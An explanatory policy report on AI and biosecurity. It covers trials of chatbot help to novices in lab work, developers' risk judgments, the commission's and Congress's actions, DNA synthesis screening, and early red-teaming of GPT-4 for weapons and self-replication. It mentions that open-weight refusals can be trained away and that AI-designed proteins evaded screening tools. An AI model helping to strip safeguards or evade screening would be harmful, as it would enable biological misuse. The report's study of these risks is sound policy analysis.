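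The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. There were also few participants, they knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. But the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the best results from them and may benefit more as people become better at using chatbots.

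The staff's other argument was about laboratory work, which is different from giving written answers. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, tested that argument in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models did not have the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The people who judged the results did not know which group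 a sample came from.

Three of the tasks were the core of the process. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five without (6.6 percent). For a "typical" task, the researchers estimated that a language model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a modest hindrance (0.74 times) to a substantial help (2.6 times). The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69 percent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with language models also finished that task about six days sooner, and they generally got further in the remaining tasks before failing.

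The participants' accounts fit the staff's view of hands-on skill fairly well. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The people with language models considered the models less useful by the end of the study than near the beginning, while the people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

But the trial is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result probably rules out a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but not a moderate one. The trial also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face,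 such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. According to a later analysis described by Chan and colleagues, such trials understate the danger because the newest models can guide a user accurately through work that researchers had thought would require a teacher.

Neither study came from the commission or the Pentagon. The laboratory trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. One of the trial's two senior authors works at METR.

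### What the developers report

AI companies have moved further from the staff's judgment than the laboratory trial alone would justify. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some of its next models to reach the "high" risk level in its own safety rules, and that it was worried about "novice uplift", meaning help that lets beginners do what they otherwise could not. According to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for NTI, by April 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic judged that their newest models gave meaningful help to people with some technical background, though not the equivalent of an expert's help with a novel weapon.

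In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic had found this harder to judge for Mythos 5 in June, when it wrote that the model without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It considered the help from Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model from the same year, to be limited.

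These are companies' judgments of their own products, and they rest partly on written tests, which the laboratory trial suggests can overstate what a novice can do in practice. A company may also prefer to be cautious, since underestimating the danger is much worse than overestimating it. Still, an AI company has little commercial reason to announce that its product could help make a weapon, and two competitors have reached much the same view.

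The staff's sentence can still be defended as a claim about risk rather than ability. Teran reports that Anthropic described the remaining catastrophic biological risk from its April model as "very low but not negligible" with safeguards in place. But this defense depends on the safeguards, which companies built because the results of testing their models worried them. It is weaker for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or steers away from an average of 88.9 percent of harmful requests across several kinds of harm, but someone who has the files can try to train those refusals away.

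### The rest of the table in 2026

The staff's entry for experts with chatbots, "none of concern currently", is now the most outdated. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses, and the staff had listed help with such troubleshooting as an advantage. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading model scored 43.8 percent on the test, against 22.1 percent for virologists answering within their own specialties. Anthropic's warning about well-resourced actors also applies to this entry.

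Design tools are also more accessible to amateurs now. Teran reports that coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs for a user, have made computational biology software much easier to use. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on three computer-based biology tasks. One was getting past the screening of DNA orders, which the staff had treated in January 2024 as something an expert might do with a design tool. Every agent tested did better than the median human expert on all three tasks, although the agents were weaker where a task called for new reasoning. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) measures how well language models operate protein design tools. Its developers still list measuring how much this helps a person as future work.

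Commission officials attended a workshop, described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), where several participants emphasized that language models can reduce the knowledge that malicious users need. Others were more concerned with design tools, which may enable a skilled person to do more.

The staff had attributed nearly all the danger to skilled users of AI, but the evidence is thinnest for that risk. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of AI-enabled biological tools, and noted that most risk assessments had dealt with general chatbots.

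## What happened when biosecurity groups asked the commission for mandatory tests?

On April 9, 2024, ten weeks after the biotechnology commission's staff published their policy options, four organizations sent the commission a joint reply. They were the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI's biology program, and the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs at Texas A&M University, which works on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) praised the commission and supported many of the options. It also asked for a legal requirement, which none of the eleven options contained, that developers test their most capable AI models for pandemic risk before releasing them.

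Tom Inglesby, one of the authors and the director of the Johns Hopkins center, had already made a similar proposal to a Senate subcommittee in November 2023. That month the center also brought together leading AI companies, government officials and biosecurity experts, and concluded that they needed a forum for sharing red-teaming results. The authors cited the AI commission's final report only for its ideas on recruiting and training people.

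### Tests before release

The groups saw a gap in the commission's interim report. It discussed DNA screening and wastewater monitoring, which they considered critical, but they also wanted protection at an earlier stage, when the danger is still only a software capability.

They also wanted to keep the duty narrow. They had concluded from years of work on the rules for risky laboratory research that the government should clearly define which risks call for extra oversight, and they asked the commission to prioritize two. One is AI that makes it faster or easier to bring back potential pandemic viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories and collections. The other is AI that helps someone create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. They urged AI companies to concentrate their red teaming on such threats and to look beyond agents that do not spread from person to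 person. They argued that if the government guarded against this small set of risks, the vast majority of AI work in biotechnology could go ahead unobstructed.

Under their proposal, companies that develop models with significant potential for misuse would have to evaluate and red-team them. A federal agency would then audit the models by checking the companies' red teaming and testing the most advanced models itself. If the tests found a pandemic-level risk, the developer might limit the training data, try to make the model unlearn some of it, or keep the dangerous output from the public.

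Hopkins and colleagues doubted that any agency had the authority to do this. Although NIST was writing guidelines for developers, they found it unclear who in the government could audit a model, or what the government could do about a dangerous one. They therefore wanted the agency to report to Congress on the new powers it would need. This partly addressed the main weakness of the staff's independent group, its lack of power over companies. But the groups did not define a "highly capable" model or suggest a penalty for refusing a test, and they left the power to act on a bad result to a later law.

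They asked for less on biological design tools. They wanted funders and developers to reconsider the academic norm of open sharing for tools with particularly dangerous abilities, and to consider managing access to them. They thought the staff's independent group should assess most tools quickly and reserve rigorous assessment for those that make pandemic pathogens cheaper, faster or easier to produce. They doubted that the staff's proposed guidance on publishing the code of harmful models would help much, because collaborators have already shared the dangerous information by the time a scientist publishes. They preferred that the government review the work before it is funded or begins.

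### The objection to competition

The four groups objected to the staff's idea of adjusting AI oversight based on comparisons with rival countries. They called such comparisons useful, but thought oversight should mainly aim to protect the public from the worst consequences, above all pandemics.

The two approaches lead to different policies when a rival is catching up. If competition sets the level of oversight, Chinese progress becomes a reason to test American models less, even though a model that could help someone start a pandemic is just as dangerous whichever country is ahead. The argument for the staff's approach is that heavy rules might give the lead to a country with weaker safeguards, leaving the world no safer. The groups did not answer this argument directly, but their proposal would burden the industry little if it really applied to only a few models and a few risks. They also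 accepted that good policy has to leave room for a healthy biotechnology industry.

They supported the staff's proposal for yearly intelligence assessments of threats, but similarly noted that an assessment does not by itself reduce risk.

### One new body with five duties

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* on April 8, 2025, a day short of a year after the groups' reply. The commission marked 18 of the report's 49 recommendations as top priorities. Protection from harm is one of the 18, and it comes last in the chapter "Out-Innovate Our Strategic Competitors". The commission also published this part, Section 4.4, separately online as *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*.

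The section opens by criticizing tools the government already uses, including the moratorium, which the commission called "essentially a stop-work order on innovation". As an example, it cited the early days of genetic engineering, when researchers paused their own work and spent years designing safety rules with the government. It also cited the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, in which many industry leaders demanded a pause on large AI experiments. The commission complained that the government had taken a year after ChatGPT's release to create the AI Safety Institute, and that this "reactive approach lowered confidence in its ability to oversee transformational technology". It added that innovators lose time, money and public trust whenever they have to slow down unexpectedly.

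The AI example does not fit the argument well, because the companies that build the largest models never paused. It better supports a complaint that the government was late, which could be a reason to test AI models early. But the commission was drawing a lesson for biotechnology, which had "not yet reached its ChatGPT moment". The commission did not explain what the institute was for.

The commission proposed, as one possible solution, a single new body to take over biosafety and biosecurity work now spread across many agencies. It called the Commerce Department, which already housed the AI Safety Institute, the logical place for this body. In a note, it cited three earlier papers in support, one published by the Scowcroft Institute in January 2025. At least one of the four groups therefore probably influenced the recommendation, though not on the testing of AI models.

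The body would have five duties, of which the first, identifying emerging risks, could most easily cover AI. The body would continually assess threats and vulnerabilities, "including lab testing of equipment and advanced tools". It would also collect reports of concerns from companies and universities, and run a channel for whistleblowers. A program that designs proteins is an advanced tool, and an official might stretch the term to include a chatbot. But the wording suggests laboratory equipment, and nothing in the section would entitle the body to obtain a model from a company that refused to provide it.

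The body would also fund research on using machine learning to judge how worrying a new DNA sequence or organism is. Another research topic is "systematic and streamlined risk assessments", and funding for it could pay for better ways to test design tools.

It would carry out its third duty, encouraging good practice, largely through the agencies that fund research. That could affect a university laboratory that builds a design tool with a federal grant, but probably not a company that trains a chatbot with its own money.

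Only the fourth duty, overseeing policy, comes with enforcement powers. The body would run the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, enforce gene synthesis screening, and license laboratories at the two highest containment levels. These powers apply to organisms, DNA orders, buildings and people. The body would deal with software only when helping other agencies with their own policies, for instance on cybersecurity for "biological algorithms and data". That means protecting the algorithms from attackers, which is closer to assurance testing than to model testing.

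The last duty is to work with other countries on standards and share information with them. It could cover AI models, but it would not require anyone to test them.

Axios had described the proposal as a body for safety evaluations. That description is fair for biotechnology, but none of the five duties gives AI companies a new obligation to test their models.

### What the rest of the report contains

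The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology wrote about AI throughout its final report, nearly always as a source of discoveries. In the six chapters and the glossary, it mentioned the AI Safety Institute once, in the passage about the pause, and "biological design tools" once, in an argument for collecting more biological data. In those sections, it did not mention red teaming or propose testing AI models for biological danger.

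The commission mentioned several kinds of testing and risk assessment but did not say that any of them would examine AI models. A diagram of the work that the new body might bring together includes "gene synthesis security stress testing", a kind of adversarial testing of the companies that make DNA. A list of research facilities that the country lacks includes "risk-assessment testbeds". The commission also summarized a study it had ordered from the National Academies, which proposed a research network, led by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, with a program for "robust risk assessments".

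The commissioners did regard AI as dangerous in the wrong hands. They wrote that biotechnology "supercharged by AI" could let adversaries cause "quiet and unstoppable chaos", and they included non-state actors among those who might misuse biology. They also predicted that people will soon be able to engineer biology as easily as anyone can now use computers, which once required special coding skills. That prospect worries people who test chatbots, but the commissioners presented it as good news. To counter non-state attackers, they proposed defensive technology, such as a system for detecting unfamiliar pathogens early.

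| | Request of the four groups, April 2024 | Staff option, January 2024 | Final report, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models | Mandatory evaluation and red teaming of highly capable models before release | An independent group overseen by NIST; no duty on developers | No proposal for AI models; a new body would assess biotechnology risks |
| Power over developers | An agency audits models and tells Congress what further powers it needs | None | None for AI; enforcement for pathogens, DNA orders and laboratories |
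| Harmful models and their code | Review before the work starts | Guidance on publication | No proposal |
| Comparison with rivals | One input; protecting the public comes first | An office whose findings would help set AI oversight | An Office of Global Competition Analysis |
| Laboratories that scientists operate remotely | Checks on users and samples before the network opens | A national network | A national network, without those conditions |
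| Biological data | Controlled access to data that raise pandemic risk | Common standards | Common standards, with access controls based on sensitivity |
| Gene synthesis screening | Mandatory for makers; buyers must use makers that screen | Not among the options | The new body would enforce it |

The commission took up the staff's proposals for promoting biotechnology and watching rivals. It turned the network of remote laboratories into a three-phase program and described the work of the competition office in some detail. It did not keep either of the two oversight options in recognizable form.

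The row on data shows that the groups and the commission differed over what makes data sensitive. The groups worried about data on how well a pathogen spreads or evades immunity. The commission defined sensitive biological data as data that could identify a person or a group of people. Its examples of why data on other organisms might need protection were manufacturing conditions and farm yields, which are trade secrets.

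The groups got more of what they asked for on gene synthesis screening. The commission noted that the government's standards were still voluntary in February 2025 and wanted the new body to enforce screening. It did not adopt the groups' request that buyers be required to order only from companies that screen.

### Why might the commission have left the tests out?

The commissioners approved the final report unanimously, and none of their statements in it explains the omission. Alexander Titus, one of the commissioners, wrote that AI was "supercharging our ability to discover biobased products" and that the country must not let up in the race. Eric Schmidt mentioned AI research as a way to improve production. Paul Arcangeli, a former staff director of the House Armed Services Committee, came closest to the subject when he wrote that the meeting of biotechnology and AI "amplifies opportunities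 and risks", but he proposed giving Congress more technical experts of its own. The reasons therefore have to be inferred from the report's contents, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The commission's mandate partly explains why it did not propose testing general chatbots. The commission wrote that it was making recommendations only within the scope of biotechnology, and it left the full range of biological threats to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. On a strict reading, a general chatbot falls outside biotechnology. But the founding law allowed the commissioners to go further, and they did make recommendations about AI, including federal standards for biological data that AI models can use. They also did not propose testing programs that design proteins, which are clearly within their subject.

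The effect of the change of administration is harder to judge. The commission finished its research in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office and revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. It welcomed the new administration as a chance for a concerted strategy. Asking for mandatory tests of AI models then would have been awkward, especially for a commission that wanted agreement from both parties. But the commission kept some references to the old policy. The diagram in Section 4.4 still includes the "Executive Order on Safe and Secure AI" among the government's existing work, and the passage on the AI Safety Institute criticizes the government for creating it too slowly. A draft from before the November 2024 election would show whether the commission ever planned to recommend tests.

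The commission certainly wanted to avoid burdening industry. It wrote that policies should not stifle innovation, and much of its second chapter is about simplifying the regulation of biotechnology products. Yet in Section 4.4 it asked for compulsory licenses for high-containment laboratories and enforcement of gene synthesis screening, so it was willing to recommend binding rules, at least where it believed companies wanted them. It described the gene synthesis industry as "united in calling for a measured, enforceable, and standardized approach" and reported no similar demand from AI developers. Reluctance to burden companies therefore explains the omission of mandatory tests for AI models only in combination with another factor, such as a lack of pressure from the AI industry or a belief that the danger from AI models was less urgent.

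The commission may also have thought that the AI Safety Institute was already doing the work. The institute was in the department where the commission wanted to put its new body, and a second group of testers there might have looked like the duplication that the commission complained about elsewhere. This explanation is plausible for chatbots, but the commission did not include the institute among the organizations that it said the new body should work with. It also did not respond to the groups' warning that perhaps no agency had the authority to audit a model. Even if the commissioners were relying on the institute, it could test a company's model before release only with the company's consent.

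The focus on China fits the evidence best, because it explains both what the commission kept and what it dropped. The commissioners summarized their strategy as two tracks, "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". Remote laboratories, better data and a competition office each help with at least one of these. A test that might delay an American model helps with neither, unless one starts from the danger to the public, as the four groups had asked the commission to do. Gene synthesis screening is a partial exception, but the commission could also defend it as something the industry needed to grow.

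The public text may not include all of the commission's proposals on AI models, because the commission also issued a classified annex on how policymakers should prioritize biotechnology for national security. The annex might have recommended that the government quietly test Chinese or American models for its own information. It could hardly have met the four groups' request for mandatory tests, since Congress would have to pass a public law to impose that duty on private companies.

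## Which of the commissions' proposals did Congress take up?

Congress has enacted proposals from both commissions. Most of them help the Pentagon use AI or biotechnology, support American companies or hinder Chinese ones. Few protect against biological misuse, and the most important proposal of that kind, mandatory screening of DNA orders, is still only a bill as of December 2026.

### The AI commission and NIST

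The AI commission achieved some of its best results through recommendations it sent to Congress during 2020, which influenced the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. The act became law on January 1, 2021, two months before the commission's final report. The commission had wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, to report directly to the Secretary of Defense, but Congress put it under the Deputy Secretary. The commission had also proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers who cannot afford their own, and Congress ordered a task force to plan one.

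The commission had less success with its bigger proposals. It asked for a Technology Competitiveness Council led by the Vice President, a new academy to train technologists for government, and $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by fiscal 2026. Congress created neither institution and provided far less than $32 billion a year for the research.

Counts of the commission's successes vary greatly depending on who is counting, because Congress rarely records where a provision came from, its staff rewrite what they borrow, and other people were often asking for the same thing. Stanford University's AI institute, for example, was campaigning for a shared research cloud at about the same time as the commission. The proposals that succeeded mostly dealt with research and the organization of the Pentagon, and none required a company to test an AI model for misuse.

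The act of January 2021 gave NIST more work on AI, and the Commerce Department later chose NIST as the home of the AI Safety Institute. One part of the act, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, required NIST to support standards for trustworthy AI and to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks within two years. NIST published the framework in January 2023. It had also been testing face recognition programs, which companies submitted voluntarily, since the early 2000s. In December 2019 it reported that many of these programs made more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others.

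NIST would probably have had nearly the same role in 2023 without the AI commission. President Trump ordered NIST to plan the government's part in AI standards in February 2019, a month before the commission began work. That May, three senators introduced a bill under which NIST would have developed measures for evaluating AI algorithms. In March 2020, the leaders of the House science committee introduced the version that became law. The commission supported this work, but Congress had already given NIST much of it by the time the commission's final report recommended that NIST provide metrics and tools.

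Congress also framed NIST's new duties around trustworthiness and bias, which is closer to assurance testing than to model testing. It did not give NIST the power to require a company to provide a model.

### Biotechnology in the defense acts

Four of the biotechnology commission's proposals entered the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024). The Pentagon has to publish a biotechnology roadmap every year and set up a "sandbox", a secure setting where it and companies can develop uses for AI in biotechnology. The intelligence agencies have to assess China's biotechnology and write a strategy for identifying biotechnology threats, especially weak points in supply chains. The sandbox closely resembles an option for promoting AI that the commission's staff listed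 in January 2024.

President Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 in December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026) reported. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*, the act's main biotechnology provisions require the Pentagon to write a biotechnology strategy, open a Biotechnology Management Office and ensure that military requirements allow for bio-based products. They also put existing biomanufacturing programs into permanent law. The BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal dealings with certain foreign biotechnology suppliers, is part of the same law. With Honor Action, a group that says it helped establish the biotechnology commission, counted 17 enacted provisions that the commission had supported.

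The commission did not originate the BIOSECURE Act, though it may have helped the stalled bill pass. Legislators introduced the act in early 2024, and several commissioners endorsed it that year, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025). It failed in that Congress, and the commission's final report called for something similar. The strategy and the management office are better evidence of the commission's influence, since they follow the report's advice to spread biotechnology through the Pentagon. The effect may still be modest. BioCentury's *Defense bill's China, biotech research provisions likely to have limited impact* (2025) predicted that both the restrictions on Chinese firms and the help for Pentagon-funded research would do little.

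Legislators on the commission helped it get so much into the act. Representative Ro Khanna, a commissioner, is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for cyber and innovative technologies, which passed four of the biotechnology provisions as amendments. According to Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025), Khanna said that much remained to be done on matters under other committees. That may partly explain the shortage of measures against misuse, because DNA companies and AI developers mostly fall under those committees. But this explanation has limits, because Congress has used defense bills to pass laws that reach far beyond the Pentagon, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the BIOSECURE Act.

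The act for fiscal 2027 is unfinished. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cites the Senate version by its bill number.

The House committee's draft had ten biotechnology provisions in the text of the bill, according to NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026). They included research prizes, portable biomanufacturing, a trial of remotely operated laboratories, and a new treatment for uniforms. One provision, a trial of pathogen monitoring at some military bases, partly through wastewater, was clearly about biological danger.

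NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) names two provisions in the Senate draft. One would stop certain Pentagon partners from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to hostile foreign entities. The other would require the Pentagon to develop a way of evaluating the biosecurity risks of AI models and bar it from buying models that fell short. The commission did not claim to have proposed the second provision, and its final report contained nothing like it.

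| Defense act | Status | Biotechnology provisions | Protection from misuse or outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | Law | 4 | None directly; one concerns intelligence on threats |
| Fiscal 2026 | Law | 17, by With Honor Action's count | None in the House committee's summary |
| Fiscal 2027, House committee | Pending | 10 | 1: monitoring for pathogens |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate committee | Pending | 2 | 1: AI models that the Pentagon buys |

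Two of the 16 provisions clearly concern protection from misuse or outbreaks, and neither is law yet. A generous count would also include the intelligence strategy and the ban on sharing information, for a total of four. The 16 leave out fiscal 2026, for which the summary covers only the main items.

### Bills still waiting

The commission's most important request was for a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House. Senator Young and others introduced a bill to create it, the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, around the time of the final report. The bill is still pending.

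In June 2026 Young proposed the Web of Biological Data Act with Senator Alex Padilla, a fellow commissioner, and Senator Mike Rounds. According to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026), a national laboratory would build a single point of access to biological data, starting with a pilot within two years and finishing within five. Young presented the plan as a way to support American AI and keep the Chinese Communist Party from exploiting the data.

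Two more bills followed in September (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*). One would have the Department of Homeland Security plan how to protect biotechnology companies as critical infrastructure, and the other would extend similar protection to systems that hold genetic data. Their sponsors include Young, Khanna and a third commissioner, Representative Stephanie Bice. The bills address hackers' attacks on biotechnology, such as the recent one on the drug company Amgen, but not the use of biotechnology to attack people.

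All four bills therefore mainly concern coordination, data or the security of the industry. A Wikipedia article on NSCEB reports that by September 2025, within five months of the final report, legislators had introduced about half of its recommendations as bills. But a match between a bill and a recommendation doesn't by itself show that the commission prompted the bill. One of the bills that a Congressional Research Service note says could fulfill a recommendation, on joint research by two departments, had passed the House two weeks before the commission published its report.

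### Gene synthesis screening before the commission

Nucleic acid screening, the commission's main proposal against misuse that Congress might make compulsory, is much older than the commission. In 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended common screening standards and wanted to tie federal funding to the use of companies that met them, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Several DNA companies formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on a screening protocol. In 2010 the government issued its first guidance, which was voluntary.

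*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists the federal steps since then. In July 2023, members of Congress introduced two sets of bills, one of them from Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, who wanted to make screening mandatory. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI safety called for a national screening framework and directed the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests for screening systems.

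In April 2024, NSCEB's staff published *Gene Synthesis Security*, a two-page paper acknowledging that Congress and the executive branch were already working on the issue. The staff were fairly skeptical of screening. They expected it to catch accidental orders and unsophisticated people, but not sophisticated attackers, who could make the DNA without a commercial supplier. They also thought that a rule applying only in the US might send customers abroad, and that AI might one day design harmful sequences that existing screening would miss, though this was probably beyond the technology of the time.

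By October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, DNA companies and other organizations had used AI to design proteins that got past some screening tools, according to Epstein and colleagues. The researchers then helped write a software patch, and on the second attempt the tools flagged 97 percent of the malicious orders.

### Testing the screening itself

NSCEB's staff paper *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (June 2024) proposed that Congress designate an agency or other body to run a repeating cycle of checking DNA companies' security and revising the standards they must meet. Companies based in the United States or shipping there would meet basic security standards, and the body would run exercises to check that they did, because a company's own statement was not enough. It would also collect reports of suspicious orders, invite some companies to take part in regular stress tests, and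 revise the standards based on what it learned.

A compliance check finds companies that ignore the rules, while a stress test can show that a company following the rules would still sell something dangerous. Researchers had placed test orders with 38 companies not long before, and 36 were willing to supply sequences that should have worried them. The industry consortium objected that the companies had known the orders came from prominent university laboratories and that its members had screened them correctly. The researchers and the consortium could both be right if the standards were too weak, which a stress test can reveal.

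The same reasoning supports red teaming chatbots, and the staff cited the consortium around the AI Safety Institute as one possible model for organizing the work. But they applied adversarial testing only to DNA companies.

The stress tests also had a precedent in Biden's order eight months earlier. But neither the tests nor the technical specifications that the order had requested from NIST were ready when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In its final report that April, the commission asked for a single new body to enforce screening. On May 5, Trump signed an order on biological research that called for a stronger framework within 90 days and a strategy for extending screening beyond federally funded buyers.

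### The 2026 bill and who deserves the credit

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in early 2026. The bill would require the Commerce Department to write rules within a year for everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, in the United States. Sellers would have to screen every order, verify their customers and look for dangerous sequences that a buyer had split among several companies. Auditors would use red teaming to check the sellers' defenses. Violations could cost a company up to $750,000. These details come from *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, a summary by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group that supports the bill.

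| Part of the bill | Earlier sources | The commission's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory screening by sellers | Eshoo and Markey's bill, 2023; the four groups, April 2024 | Baseline standards, June 2024; enforcement, April 2025 |
| Federally funded buyers must use compliant sellers | Advisory board, 2006; White House framework, 2024 | Not in its final report |
| Red teaming of sellers | Biden's AI order, 2023 | Exercises and stress tests, June 2024 |
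| A plan to consolidate federal oversight | Papers the commission cited, one from the Scowcroft Institute | Its main proposal on preventing harm, April 2025 |

Americans for Responsible Innovation credits the commission by name only for the bill's plan to consolidate oversight, which is weaker than what the commission wanted. The White House science office would review the existing authorities for 90 days and then plan how to combine them, "potentially" under one body. The bill also provides a sandbox for testing new rules, similar to the pilots in the staff's June 2024 paper.

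Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022. Two are the commission's own first paper and final report, and at least nine came before the first paper. A count of documents is weak evidence of influence, and Mehta and Hopkins both work at the Johns Hopkins center that campaigned for screening, but the order of events is hard to dispute. Also, neither Cotton nor Klobuchar sits on the commission, whereas commissioners themselves sponsored the bills on biological data and cyber defense.

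Biosecurity organizations probably contributed the most. They had worked out the policy and argued for it for years, and staff from the Johns Hopkins center had testified for a Maryland screening bill in 2021. The DNA industry's support made legislation politically easier. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained that responsible companies might welcome a law because screening costs money, so a voluntary system favors competitors who skip it. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, two large companies in the field, endorsed screening bills.

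Much of the urgency came from worry about AI. The first federal funding requirement grew out of an order on AI, and a group formed around AI policy then lobbied for the legislation. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025), written to the White House for Americans for Responsible Innovation two months after Trump's order, presented screening as a way to put "America First". In June 2026, scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter for mandatory screening, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). In the letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, the signers say they include "builders of AI", which is evidence of support among people who make AI but doesn't show that AI companies shaped the bill.

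Without the commission, the bill would probably still exist, but it might not include the plan to consolidate oversight. The commission's endorsement may have mattered more than its ideas. Skeptics could dismiss a biosecurity group as likely to favor regulation, but they could less easily dismiss a commission that wanted American biotechnology to move faster and had unanimously called for enforcement. Trump's order, which asked for proposals to cover the whole market, gave Republicans at least as good a reason to support the bill as the commission's endorsement did.

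In November 2026 the White House replaced the framework, 15 months after the deadline Trump had set. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy from certified suppliers, and NIST will red-team the suppliers and their screening software. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and only Congress can reliably bring them in. NTI wants legislators to merge the Senate bill with a House counterpart early in the next Congress. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The commission's authority expires on December 31, 2026.

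## Who began testing AI models for biological danger, and did the commissions play a part?

OpenAI ran the first publicly known tests of a language model for biological danger, starting in the second half of 2022. By then the AI commission had been closed for about a year, and the biotechnology commission had members but had not held its first official meeting. Over the next two years Anthropic, researchers at MIT and RAND, and eventually the federal government began testing models too. These early tests show who thought of the problem and why, but their results describe models that companies have since replaced. Later studies, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, give a better idea of what chatbots can do now.

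### Two companies and a classroom

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's public account of the model's risks, the company began recruiting outside experts that month to attack early versions of the model. More than 50 eventually took part. Biological risk was one of 13 kinds of expertise listed, along with chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. OpenAI chose the fields partly from problems with earlier models and partly from what users seemed interested in. It acknowledged that its recruiting probably favored risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". This is the closest the company came to explaining why it looked at biology, and it suggests that the idea came from the AI field and not from a request by Washington.

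The testers who worked on weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy, and OpenAI thought it would help people without scientific training most. But many of the answers were vague, impractical or wrong, and the company concluded that GPT-4 alone would not enable anyone to make a weapon. OpenAI gave no scores for these tests. The Financial Times (2023) reported that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months, and that most of those it interviewed were paid about $100 an hour.

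Some of these testers came from national security. Gaulkin (2023) reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* that they included experts in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads. Another was Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who studies how AI could raise or lower the risk of accidental conflict between countries. She spent about ten hours with the model and "didn't think it was that scary". Defense expertise was therefore part of the testing from the beginning, but a private company decided what to test and whom to invite.

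In the same round, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit safety organization whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to GPT-4. The center tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at both. The first big exercise of this kind therefore covered both weapons and loss of control.

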